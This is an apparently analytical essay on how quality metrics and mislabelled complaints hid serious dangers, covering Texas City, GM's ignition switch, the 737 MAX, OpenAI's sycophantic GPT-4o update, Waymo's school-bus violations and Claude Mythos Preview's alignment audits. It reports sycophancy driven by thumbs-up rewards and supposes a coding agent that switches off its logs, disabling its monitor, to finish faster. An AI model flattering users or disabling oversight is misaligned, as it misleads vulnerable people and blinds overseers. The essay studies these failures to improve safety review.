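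Ordinary warnings can look like forecasts of disaster in hindsight. Eight days before the explosion that killed 15 people at the Texas City refinery, the refinery's safety plan included a warning that the site was likely to "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". Anyone who knew the refinery's history could have made the same prediction, because 23 workers had died there in the previous 30 years, an average of one every 16 months. The warning was also about a death, not an explosion on this scale.

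Other warnings were more specific. In August 2004 the process safety manager showed colleagues that Texas City accounted for over 90% of the losses from process safety incidents in BP's refining business that year. He said such incidents were easy to ignore because they were infrequent. In February 2005, the health and safety manager wrote that the refinery was "on the verge of something bigger happening". Both warnings came before the explosion, although investigators later chose which documents to quote.

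The Baker Panel partly addresses the selection problem because it examined all five of BP's American refineries, four of which had not had a comparable disaster. It found toleration of serious departures from safe practice and apparent complacency about serious risks at all five. This suggests that such weaknesses are common and are not enough to predict which plant will explode. The panel also says it focused more on deficiencies than strengths, so its findings may exaggerate how bad the refineries were.

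Texas City stood out more in its number of leaks. It had 607 in 2004, while in 2005 Toledo had 99 and none of the other three refineries had more than 17. Texas City was the largest and most complex of the five, and refineries may have counted leaks differently, but size alone seems unlikely to explain so large a gap. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Investigation Digest* (2025) mentions a fatal fire at Toledo in 2022, but that was much too late to treat the 2005 count as a successful prediction.

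The number of overdue inspections was also a process safety measure, but it would have been less help. Texas City's reported total fell from 8,050 in 2000 to 1,788 in 2004, though gaps in the data make the totals hard to compare. At the Cherry Point refinery in Washington State, BP reported almost no overdue inspections, but the panel's consultants found that several vessels and numerous pipes were overdue.

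The official reports are not fully independent of each other either. The Chemical Safety Board modelled its Texas City inquiry on the Columbia board's work, and looked for organisational causes as well as technical ones. Leveson, who developed STAMP, advised the Columbia board and later sat on the Baker Panel. The investigators had good reasons for this approach, but their agreement that management was to blame is weaker evidence because they started with similar theories.

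### Do minor injuries predict major accidents?

In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that for every accident causing a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Safety managers draw this as a triangle, with the major injury at the top. Many took it to mean that reducing events at the bottom would also reduce those at the top, which gave them a reason to watch minor injuries.

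The ratio does not prove this, because minor injuries could outnumber major ones 29 to 1 whether or not the same hazards cause both. Heinrich's original files have not survived, so later researchers, including the safety consultant Fred Manuele, could not check his figures. Heinrich was also describing groups of accidents of the same kind. A worker who often trips on the stairs may one day be badly hurt there, but plants where fewer people trip will not necessarily have fewer explosions.

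Better data give the triangle some support. Yorio and Moore (2018), writing in *Risk Analysis*, used records from more than 25,000 American mining establishments. They found that establishments with more incidents of lower severity were more likely to have a death over time, and that more severe incidents were generally better predictors than milder ones. The result depended on how they defined severity. The study avoids much of the selection problem because it includes establishments where nobody died.

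It is less informative about explosions, because most deaths in American mines happen one at a time, in accidents with vehicles, machinery or falling objects. Those accidents have much in common with the ones that cause lesser injuries. An explosion that kills fifteen people may have quite different causes, and there are few such explosions to study, even across 25,000 establishments.

Other studies found the opposite relationship. In Finnish construction, Saloniemi and Oksanen (1998) found that years with fewer reported accidents tended to have higher death rates. Barnett and Wang (2000) found that American airlines with more non-fatal incidents had, if anything, a slightly lower risk of passenger deaths. One possible reason is that careful organisations report more of their minor problems. Both studies covered few deaths or fatal crashes, so they give more reason to doubt that fewer reported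 problems mean fewer deaths than to conclude that fewer reported problems mean more deaths.

These studies suggest that minor failures help to predict serious ones when both have the same causes. By the same reasoning, if the online shop's AI assistant invents refund policies because it relies on out-of-date documents, a fall in those errors is some evidence that it will also give fewer wrong answers about a product recall. But it provides almost no evidence about whether somebody could use the assistant to bring down a payment network.

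## What happens when a dangerous defect is handled as a quality complaint?

A minor failure can warn of a serious one only if somebody notices that they share a cause. In a large company, that depends partly on how staff first label a complaint, because the label determines who sees it and what standard they judge it by. General Motors (GM) took about ten years to recall cars with a lethal defect, and for much of that time its engineers labelled the defect a customer convenience issue.

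### How stalling became an inconvenience

The defect was an ignition switch that turned too easily. GM's specification required a torque, or turning force, of at least 15 newton-centimetres to move the key out of the "run" position. Early versions repeatedly fell below this in tests in 2001 and early 2002. The engineer in charge wrote that he was "tired of the switch from hell" and approved it anyway, to avoid delaying production or harming the switch's electrical performance. GM sold it in the Saturn Ion from 2002 and later in the Chevrolet Cobalt. The company admitted all this in a statement of facts attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint* (2015).

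The defect began as an ordinary quality failure. The part did not meet its specification, a test detected this, and somebody overruled the result.

A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could turn the key while the car was moving. The engine then stalled, and the driver lost power steering and power brakes. The airbags lost power too, so they might not inflate in a crash.

In October 2004, GM opened a report that the key might turn while the car was moving. According to an internal chronology published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2014), GM closed the report without action under a code meaning "part met requirements". The part did not meet them, and Anton Valukas, a lawyer GM's board hired to investigate, later found that a single engineer had approved the substandard switch and that the people investigating the Cobalt did not know this until 2013.

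A fuller inquiry began in November 2004. Engineers considered a stronger switch and a redesigned key, but rejected such fixes in March 2005 because none was "an acceptable business case". They thought each would cost too much, take too long and fail to solve the problem completely. The Cobalt's performance manager thought a sudden loss of power steering and brakes could be a safety problem, which GM should fix whatever the cost, but he was overruled.

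*Ethical Culture and Legal Liability* (Jennings and Trautman, 2016) quotes two rules that GM staff repeated to Valukas's investigators: "when safety is at issue, cost is irrelevant" and "cost is everything". Staff could follow both if the first applied to safety problems and the second to everything else. In *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls*, Valukas (2014) told the Senate that engineers debated whether fixes were cost-effective because they had not understood that they were dealing with a safety defect. How a problem was labelled therefore affected whether cost was considered at all, not just the problem's priority.

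In May 2005 a quality manager opened a second inquiry, noting that GM was having to buy back Cobalts from customers. Cost-of-quality calculations count buy-backs as external failure costs. Engineers agreed to change the key so that its ring hung from a small hole instead of a long slot, which would have reduced the leverage on the switch, but they then dropped the idea. The change would have cost less than a dollar per car, or about $2 million for the more than 2 million cars that GM eventually recalled. That may seem too much to spend if it only reduces complaints and buy-backs, but not if it prevents deaths.

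The engineers who studied the stalls did not realise that the airbags shut down as well, although some GM employees had understood the connection between the ignition and the airbags by 2001. The engineers therefore saw the problem as what the Valukas report called "something annoying but not particularly problematic" (quoted in GM Authority, 2014). According to Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect*, the Cobalt's quality manager had a stall while driving and still regarded stalling as a convenience issue. He could feel the engine stop, but without a crash he had no way to notice that the airbags had stopped working.

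GM was enthusiastic about quality. In May 2004, its vice president of quality for North America told staff to treat every issue as a potential defect and to escalate problems they could not stop. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *GMs Board Is Seen as Slow in Reacting to Safety Crisis*, a summary of New York Times reporting, reports that GM's directors rarely discussed vehicle safety outside periodic reviews of product quality.

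### From a mistaken label to concealment

Ignorance about the airbags explains only part of the delay, because people could see that stalling was dangerous without knowing about them. In June 2005, after press reports of stalling, two GM safety executives drove a Cobalt and found that a driver's knee could easily switch off the engine. GM publicly acknowledged the problem but told a newspaper that it was not a safety issue. A columnist at the Cleveland Plain Dealer found it funny that anyone would "pretend that turning off the engine by mistake isn't a safety issue".

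In February 2005, GM had already sent dealers, but not car owners, a warning that mentioned a potential "stall" (Valukas, 2014, *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company*). In December, GM replaced it with a bulletin that omitted the word. A senior manager had ordered the omission to avoid attracting attention from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety. As a result, a dealer who searched for "stall" after a customer complained would not find the bulletin. The bulletin offered a plastic insert for the key, but only about 430 customers received one over the next nine years.

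Observers disagree about how sincere the "convenience" label was. Valukas told the U.S. House of Representatives that staff treated the switch as "a convenience matter" until about 2009, and that he had found nobody who knowingly withheld safety information about it. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, called his report a corporate defence against criminal charges and accused him of omitting evidence that senior managers regarded stalling as a safety defect. The 2015 statement of facts partly supports both accounts. It says that engineers did not believe the switch was a safety problem, but also shows that a manager chose his words to keep the regulator from looking closely.

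GM had a good opportunity to reconsider in March 2010, when it recalled Cobalts for an unrelated power steering fault. In doing so, it accepted that losing power steering was by itself a safety defect. The ignition switch caused the same loss and others, but GM did not recall the cars for it. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week*, which draws lessons for hospitals, points out that the Valukas report repeatedly describes how hard it was to change a classification once somebody had made it.

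Meanwhile, GM was investigating the airbags as a separate problem. The first death the statement describes occurred in July 2004. In 2007, a police officer in Wisconsin and researchers at Indiana University each suggested that the key's position had prevented airbags from inflating in a fatal crash, and the researchers cited GM's own bulletin about the switch. GM began tracking such crashes that year but did not make the connection itself until much later.

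One reason was that the engineer who had approved the switch secretly corrected it in April 2006, authorising a stronger version for new cars but keeping the old part number. As a result, investigators could not understand why the airbag failures seemed confined to older cars. In 2012 a group of GM engineers at a salvage yard noticed how easily one car's key turned, and used scales for weighing fish, bought from a local bait shop, to measure the force needed to turn it.

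By the spring of 2012, some GM staff knew that the switch could disable the airbags. GM then waited about 20 months to tell the regulator and the public, and misclassification cannot explain that delay. The company admitted concealing the defect during that period and forfeited $900 million. The first recall, in February 2014, covered about 700,000 vehicles.

### How many people died

GM at first linked 13 deaths to the switch, and by 2015 it acknowledged 15. An independent compensation fund that GM paid for accepted 124 of 473 death claims and 275 injury claims, and offered $594.5 million in total, according to its final report (reproduced in Autoblog, 2015).

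The fund did not establish that the switch caused all 124 deaths that CNNMoney (2015) attributed to it. To pay families quickly, the fund made no engineering finding about whether the switch had caused each crash, and it ignored evidence of drivers' mistakes. The files for 92 of the 124 death claims contained clear evidence of factors such as speeding, drink or drugs, or an unfastened seat belt. The count may therefore include deaths that the switch did not cause, and it leaves out any victims whose families never applied.

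The dates of the crashes show more clearly what harm the delay may have caused. Of the 399 claims the fund accepted, 271 came from accidents on or after 10 July 2009, more than four years after GM closed its first full inquiry.

### The hazard rating of the 737 MAX

Aviation has formal rules for classifying severity, but a wrong classification can still cause harm. In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. In March 2019, another flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed, killing 157. On both flights, a sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, and software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down.

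In American aviation, the target of one failure in a billion flight hours applies only to "catastrophic" failures. A "hazardous" failure should occur less often than about once in 10 million hours, and a "major" one less often than once in 100,000. Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as major. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee explained in its 2019 report on the Lion Air crash that, because of this rating, Boeing did not have to do two more rigorous analyses. One works through the ways each part could fail, and the other traces a dangerous outcome back to its possible causes. Either might have drawn attention to MCAS's reliance on a single sensor at a time.

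The rating depended on pilots quickly recognising and correcting the problem. Boeing tested this in a simulator, but the U.S. National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in 2019 that the tests had not reproduced the sensor failure. In the accidents, that failure also made the control column shake and set off warnings about airspeed and altitude, so the simulator pilots faced an easier problem than the airline crews. A 2020 report by the House transportation committee described a Boeing test pilot who took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing later increased how far MCAS could move the tail surface at a time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but the rating remained major.

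Boeing's assumption had some basis. The night before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft, cut electric power to the tail surface and landed safely, but they had help from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit. They recorded the airspeed and altitude warnings in the maintenance log, but not the shaking control column or how they had regained control. Mechanics therefore treated the fault as an instrument problem, and the aircraft took off the next morning with the same bad sensor.

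### A door plug without bolts

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. The panel was a door plug, which fills the space for an exit that the airline does not need. Nobody died, and eight people had minor injuries.

According to the NTSB's final report, published in 2025, the four bolts that should have secured the plug were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug so that others could repair nearby rivets. Boeing's procedure required a record of the work, which would have prompted an inspection, but nobody made the record. The plug then shifted over about 150 flights until it came off.

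The NTSB blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight. For at least ten years, the company had known of problems with its procedure for removing parts, and its instructions were unclear about when a job needed a record. A missing record is usually a minor lapse, but the harm it can do depends on which part was removed.

The two Boeing failures had nearly opposite causes. The 737 MAX software did what Boeing designed it to do, so better factory inspection would not have corrected it. The door plug was safe as designed, and a routine check of its four bolts would have kept it in place. Aircraft makers therefore need strict quality control, but it cannot protect passengers from a design that somebody has wrongly rated as tolerable.

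### Labels in a bug queue

Software companies, including those that sell AI, sort complaints by type and priority in a bug queue. Suppose a customer reports that ten minutes of an AI coding agent's activity are missing from the logs, and an employee labels the report "logging, low priority". If the agent switched off the logs to finish a task faster, it also disabled the monitor that reads them. In that case, the missing logs are a mild symptom of a lost safeguard, as the Cobalt's stall was.

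A report labeled "logging" should therefore still get a severity review if a safeguard may have stopped working, an agent may have acted without permission, or private data may have reached a stranger. The reviewer should ask what else depends on whatever failed before anyone discusses the cost of a fix. At GM, asking this would have led reviewers to the airbags, which depended on the ignition switch.

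Random checks are a poor way to catch a rare mislabeled report. If staff label 10,000 reports a month as routine and one of them conceals a serious danger, a reviewer who rereads 200 at random has a 2% chance of finding it.

A sensible rule would let anyone raise a report's severity, but let only someone outside the product team lower it, with written evidence. Under that rule, the Cobalt's performance manager could have forced a safety review on his own. NHTSA complained in 2013 that GM tended to focus on proving that a problem was not a safety defect, which puts the burden of proof on whoever is worried. A company should also reopen old reports whenever its standard changes, as GM's apparently did with the power steering recall of 2010.

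These rules would produce false alarms, and reviewers who get too many may stop taking them seriously. A company can limit false alarms by keeping the triggers narrow, but it will then miss some dangers that nobody thought to list.

Rare and puzzling complaints need their own label, such as "unexplained", so that staff do not close them just because a part seems to meet its requirements. Someone should then compare them with reports from other teams. GM opened six engineering inquiries into the switch in about five years, but they were probably based on the same assumptions and so gave little more protection than a single inquiry would have.

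Measures of speed can make this worse. In November 2013, GM showed NHTSA that its average time from identifying a problem to carrying out a recall had fallen from 160 days in 2008 to 84 in 2012. That average covered only completed recalls, so it could not include the ignition switch, which had entered the formal recall process just two days earlier, after about 804 days of investigation. A software team that reports how quickly it closes bugs will also leave out the ones it has not solved, and it has a reason to close the puzzling ones early.

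### Where AI differs from cars and aircraft

The comparison with AI holds for how people sort complaints. AI companies also divide knowledge among teams, and staff who know how a chatbot's tone has changed may not know which safeguards depend on that tone. But the comparison fails in two ways that affect the remedy.

When a company runs its model on its own servers, an update can expose millions of people to a new fault within a day, whereas GM's switch spread over several years as people bought cars. Reports of the fault also arrive sooner, but a committee that meets once a week may be too slow to act on them. The company can withdraw an update quickly, as OpenAI did with a version of ChatGPT in April 2025, while GM had to bring cars back to dealers one at a time. Releasing an update to a small group first gives staff time to investigate odd complaints. None of this helps with models that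 people have already downloaded, because the developer cannot recall them.

The other difference is that engineers usually cannot trace a model's behaviour to a single part. Once GM's engineers suspected the switch, they could measure it with fishing scales and correct it with a longer spring and plunger. A chatbot's answer depends on billions of numbers set in training, its instructions, its tools and the conversation. Retraining may stop the exact answer a customer reported but not similar ones, so engineers can be less sure that they have fixed a model than that they have fixed a switch.

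AI companies can at least avoid GM's confusion over part numbers. If they give every version its own name and keep a copy, staff can test the question behind a puzzling complaint on both the old and new models and compare the answers. They would need to repeat the test many times, because a model may answer the same question differently.

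## Have good product metrics hidden harm in AI products?

The clearest record of an AI company weighing a vague complaint against good figures comes from OpenAI. In late April 2025, it updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic, meaning that it told people what pleased them. Besides flattering users, it endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew it within days. A week after the launch, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained how the update had passed the company's checks. The account is OpenAI's own, but much of it reflects badly on the company, which makes it easier to believe.

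### Four checks before the launch

OpenAI tests a new model on fixed sets of questions before any customer sees it. These offline tests covered mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness, and OpenAI used the results to estimate how useful people would find the model. The April update's results generally looked good, including those on its behaviour.

Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model in sessions OpenAI calls "vibe checks", which are meant to catch what automated tests miss. Some testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery. Nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, although people at OpenAI had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while.

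The safety tests could stop a launch, but they mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, and also covered answers to questions about suicide and health. OpenAI had some tests for deception and for hallucination (stating made-up facts as true), but used them more to track progress than to block releases. The update presumably passed the safety tests, since OpenAI runs them before it tries a model on the public. The focus on malicious users left out cases such as someone who asks whether to quit a job in a rage and is told that it is a brilliant idea.

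The last check was an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new model and compares their reactions with everyone else's. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which of two answers people preferred, and how much they used the product. The people who tried the update seemed to like it.

### How good changes combined badly

In the reinforcement learning stage of OpenAI's training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also included changes to the use of memory and newer data.

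OpenAI had tested the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. It initially assessed that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 3 points below a frank one, and two training changes each add 2 points to the flattering answer. Either change alone leaves the flattering answer 1 point behind, but both together put it 1 point ahead.

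The chemical reactor's alarm rule and cooling system also worked well on their own but badly together. OpenAI, however, tested the combined model and put it through its usual checks before launch. Testing the whole system was not enough, because none of the tests checked for the fault.

The trial on users was also a weaker check than it seemed, because it counted thumbs up, which the training had just rewarded the model for earning. A model that had learned to flatter people would do well at both. Users who click thumbs up are also judging answers to their own questions. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who thought that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the question and judges the answer.

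Lambert, who writes about language model training, thought OpenAI had complicated its training faster than it had improved its tests. He rejected a theory he had heard from respected colleagues, that OpenAI had made ChatGPT flattering on purpose and withdrew the update only because people objected.

### A missing test and an overruled warning

OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, even though its Model Spec, a public document that sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. Some OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI had a written requirement but no test to enforce it, which is a lapse in ordinary quality control.

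The decision to launch was a different kind of failure. OpenAI had to choose between a vague warning from its testers and its good figures. It launched the update, citing positive signals from users. Willison (2025), a programmer commenting on OpenAI's account, thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and user trials over the testers. Lambert was more sympathetic. He estimated that OpenAI had perhaps hundreds of measurements to consider, most of them encouraging, and pointed out that researchers are used to trusting measurements over gut feelings.

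This is direct evidence that good quality measures can hide a problem, because OpenAI has said it released the update on the strength of them. But OpenAI knew something was wrong by Sunday 27 April, only two days after it completed the launch. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day. OpenAI published no estimate of how many people the update had harmed, so the episode shows how a release decision can go wrong but not how much damage followed.

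OpenAI promised changes that addressed both failures. It said it would add tests for sycophancy to the release process. It also said it would treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was a tester's impression and the user trials looked good. The second promise matters more for faults that nobody has written a test for, but it is harder to keep because testers will sometimes dislike a model that is safe.

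The user trial may even have measured most people's experience accurately. Lambert wondered whether the update was a better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate. If 97 people in 100 want help with an email and enjoy the warmer tone, the average for all 100 will look good whatever happens to the other three. OpenAI admitted that people seeking deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus.

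### How many people the percentages represent

Six months later, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

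ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converted the first two rates into 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week. By the same arithmetic, the third rate also comes to 1.2 million, though some people belong to more than one group.

These are rough estimates. OpenAI warned that when a condition is very rare, even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. A detector that wrongly flagged only 0.07% of healthy users would produce 560,000 false alarms a week, as many as the estimate for psychosis and mania. The figures also do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, since any product this popular has some users in distress.

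OpenAI's tests of the model's replies are more informative about the product. The company collected more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each of the three areas and compared how often the August and October 2025 versions of GPT-5 responded as they should.

| Area tested | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% |
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 27% | 92% |
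| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% |

OpenAI's standard safety tests had long covered suicide and self-harm. OpenAI added the other two areas only in October, and the August version did much worse on them than on suicide and self-harm. The comparison is only suggestive because the three sets of conversations may not be equally hard, but we would expect this result if a company improves what it already measures.

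The August version came out three months after OpenAI promised to take such behaviour more seriously. OpenAI had disclosed the gap. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) notes that the original system card, the company's published report on testing the model, described better benchmarks for emotional distress as still in progress. OpenAI also chose test conversations that were likely to go wrong, so a score of 27% does not mean that 73% of distressed users got a bad reply.

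OpenAI estimated that, in ordinary use, replies falling short of its standards became 65% less common in the first two areas and about 80% less common in the third. It did not say how common they had been before. If one in ten of the 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning had been getting a poor reply, 42,000 people a week would still get one after a 65% reduction.

Outside clinicians also found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies from the October model than from GPT-4o. They agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, so the score partly depends on professional opinion.

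Some families blame ChatGPT for a relative's death. In one case, reported by the Australian Psychological Society, the family alleges that it guided a teenager to take his own life. His parents sued OpenAI in California in August 2025, and in November the company denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. The teenager died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the sycophantic update, so that update cannot have contributed. The lawsuit concerns the earlier version of GPT-4o, which had also passed OpenAI's checks.

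### Waymo's crash record and the school buses

Driverless cars have better safety statistics than chatbots because people have counted road crashes for decades. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo reports that its cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone, and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the areas where it operates. Its cars had about 3 of these serious crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers.

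Outside researchers have found a similar pattern. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers, counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Its report, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile, over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The researchers relied on Waymo for the mileage, which other companies do not publish. They also thought the federal reporting system was too weak to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars.

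In September 2025 a Waymo in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. NHTSA, the American car safety regulator, opened an investigation the next month. It noted that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and concluded that similar incidents had probably happened before.

Good product metrics hid harm from Waymo's self-driving cars in Austin, Texas. The city's school district, Austin ISD, checked recordings from the cameras on its buses' stop arms and found that Waymos had repeatedly passed the buses since August. A district police official told FOX 7 Austin that no bus driver had reported it (*Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*). In a letter that autumn, the district counted 19 violations, about 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that it had updated its software.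 In one of them, a student was still in the road.

The district asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. The same official told The Texas Tribune (2026) that Waymo refused. He added that human drivers who get a ticket tend not to reoffend, whereas "the Waymos were not learning". The comparison is a little unfair, because a ticket goes to one driver and the district counted a whole fleet's violations. But the cars share their software, so one fault can recur across the fleet until Waymo corrects it.

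In December, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update, which it said it had finished installing on 17 November. By mid-January, Austin's count of illegal school bus passes had reached 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*.

One of the January violations shows why the fault was hard to repair. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from federal accident investigators, describes a Waymo that stopped correctly for a bus on 12 January. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Because the error was human, a software update could prevent this only by making the car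 less dependent on the assistant's answer.

### Was the crash record wrong or incomplete?

Nothing about the school buses suggests that Waymo's crash figures are wrong. The figures measure most of the harm that cars do, and they show large reductions. The injury rate at Texas City, by contrast, had little to do with explosions. If a city banned Waymo because of the buses, more people might well be injured on its roads.

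But Waymo's published comparison counts only crashes, so it leaves out the violations in Austin, none of which caused one. Waymo's injury rate and mileage in Austin imply about 11 injury crashes there up to June 2026. By mid-January, the district had already recorded more than twice as many illegal passes.

The absence of collisions in 24 passes is only mildly reassuring. By the rule of three, it is compatible with a roughly one-in-eight chance of hitting a child on each pass. The true chance is surely much lower, but we cannot determine how low from the crash record.

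Waymo nevertheless used its crash record to reassure people about how its cars behave around school buses. When it announced the recall, it said its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). In January its chief safety officer said that none of the incidents had involved a collision and that Waymo was safer around school buses than human drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026).

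The second claim may be true. In the 12 January incident, five human drivers passed the same bus. But to support it, Waymo would have to compare how often its cars and human drivers pass a stopped bus when they meet one, and crash rates do not measure this.

Waymo is more careful on its safety page, where it says that the crash comparison does not establish whether the cars are safe enough, which a separate safety case is meant to do. It adds that it has not driven enough miles to compare deaths alone. No public evidence shows that Waymo kept driving at school times because its crash figures were good, so the argument that those figures delayed action is weaker than the argument against OpenAI's user trial.

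### Finding and repairing faults after release

The problems at OpenAI and Waymo can also count in favour of ordinary quality work. OpenAI noticed the flattery within three days and restored the old model. It later found a way to measure emotional distress, and its replies improved. Waymo traced a fault to its software and recalled the affected cars. No test before release could have found every problem, and both companies corrected their products far faster than GM corrected its ignition switch.

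The argument is strong in the case of the flattery because millions of people could see it, many complained, and OpenAI could reverse the change for everyone at once. The fault would have taken longer to detect if it had affected only a few lonely or delusional users, who might have enjoyed the flattery and given it a thumbs up.

It was mostly outsiders who discovered the problem with school buses, through a video in Atlanta and cameras that Austin's school district had installed to catch human drivers. A district without such cameras might not have known it had a problem.

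It is also unclear how well the repair worked. Investigators added another Austin violation, from 25 March 2026, to their inquiry, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. In November NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to check whether the update was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the date Waymo said the repair was complete.

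That is weak evidence that the update did nothing, because NHTSA's investigation covered a much longer period after the repair than before it, and by then more people were looking for violations. In Austin, the count rose from 19 in late November to 24 in mid-January. Those five violations came over about seven weeks that included school holidays, so the pace had probably slowed, but the violations had not stopped.

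Waymo said in November 2026 that it had received no citations since March, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), on the news site Bot Mutiny. This is encouraging, although schools were closed for part of that time. NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the rate fell. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the accident investigators' final report to take one to two years from the start of their inquiry in January 2026.

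Repairing faults after release also depends on the first failures being mild. Cruise, GM's driverless taxi company, had a severe failure on 2 October 2023. A human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked, hit her and stopped. The car's software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and made the car pull over, which is usually the right thing to do after a crash. The pedestrian was still underneath, and the car dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

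Cruise recalled 950 cars the following month and changed the software, but California had already suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without drivers. GM gave up the robotaxi business in December 2024. The IIHS researchers counted 50 Cruise crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. A crash in which the car drags a pedestrian adds one to such a count, and so does a crash that only damages a bumper.

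## Can safety scores improve while the danger grows?

A count of crashes leaves out how bad each one was, and even a crash rate leaves out how far the cars drive. An estimate of danger has to include all of these:

risk = rate × exposure × severity

Here the rate is failures per use, exposure is the number of uses in a given period, and severity is averaged over all the failures. The result is the expected harm for that period.

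Suppose a company sells an AI coding agent that makes a damaging mistake in one task out of 10,000. Customers give it a million tasks a month, and each mistake costs them $1,000 on average, so they can expect to lose $100,000 a month. The company then releases a version that makes mistakes one-tenth as often. Customers like it so much that they give it five times as many tasks. They also let it change live systems instead of only drafting code, so each mistake does thirty times as much harm. They can now expect 50 mistakes a month at an average of $30,000 each, for a total loss of $1.5 million, fifteen times as much as before.

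The company's quality figures would all look better, because the success rate has risen from 99.99% to 99.999% and the number of mistakes has halved. But to keep the expected loss at $100,000, the company would have had to make mistakes 150 times rarer.

Customers may still be better off, because the agent does five times as much work. But the expected loss per task has tripled from 10 to 30 cents, so growth in use accounts for only part of the increase.

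The three factors can also depend on each other. When a product fails less often, people trust it more, so they use it more and for more important work. Let r be the failure rate, and suppose that exposure times severity grows in proportion to r⁻ᵃ as r falls. The risk is then proportional to

r × r⁻ᵃ = r¹⁻ᵃ

If a is below 1, a lower failure rate still reduces the risk. If a is exactly 1, the extra trust cancels out the improvement. If a is above 1, a lower failure rate increases the risk. For the coding agent, a is about 2.2, because exposure times severity rose 150-fold while the failure rate fell tenfold.

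A driverless car's weight limits how much damage it can do in a crash, and better software doesn't change that weight. The damage an AI agent's worst mistake can do depends on the agent's skills and permissions, which have both been growing.

### The best-aligned model and the greatest risk

In April 2026, Anthropic described a real model in much the same terms. Claude Mythos Preview was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company offered it only to selected partners, to help make software more secure. The model's *System Card* (2026) called it the best-aligned model Anthropic had released, by a significant margin, on "essentially every dimension we can measure". Anthropic also thought it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model the company had released.

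In tests, attempts to misuse the model succeeded less than half as often as with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. Deceptive behaviour also fell by more than half, and reckless use of tools became rarer. Many of these results came from an automated audit, in which one AI model acts out about 1,150 written scenarios with the model being tested, and a judge model scores the tested model's behaviour on several dozen qualities.

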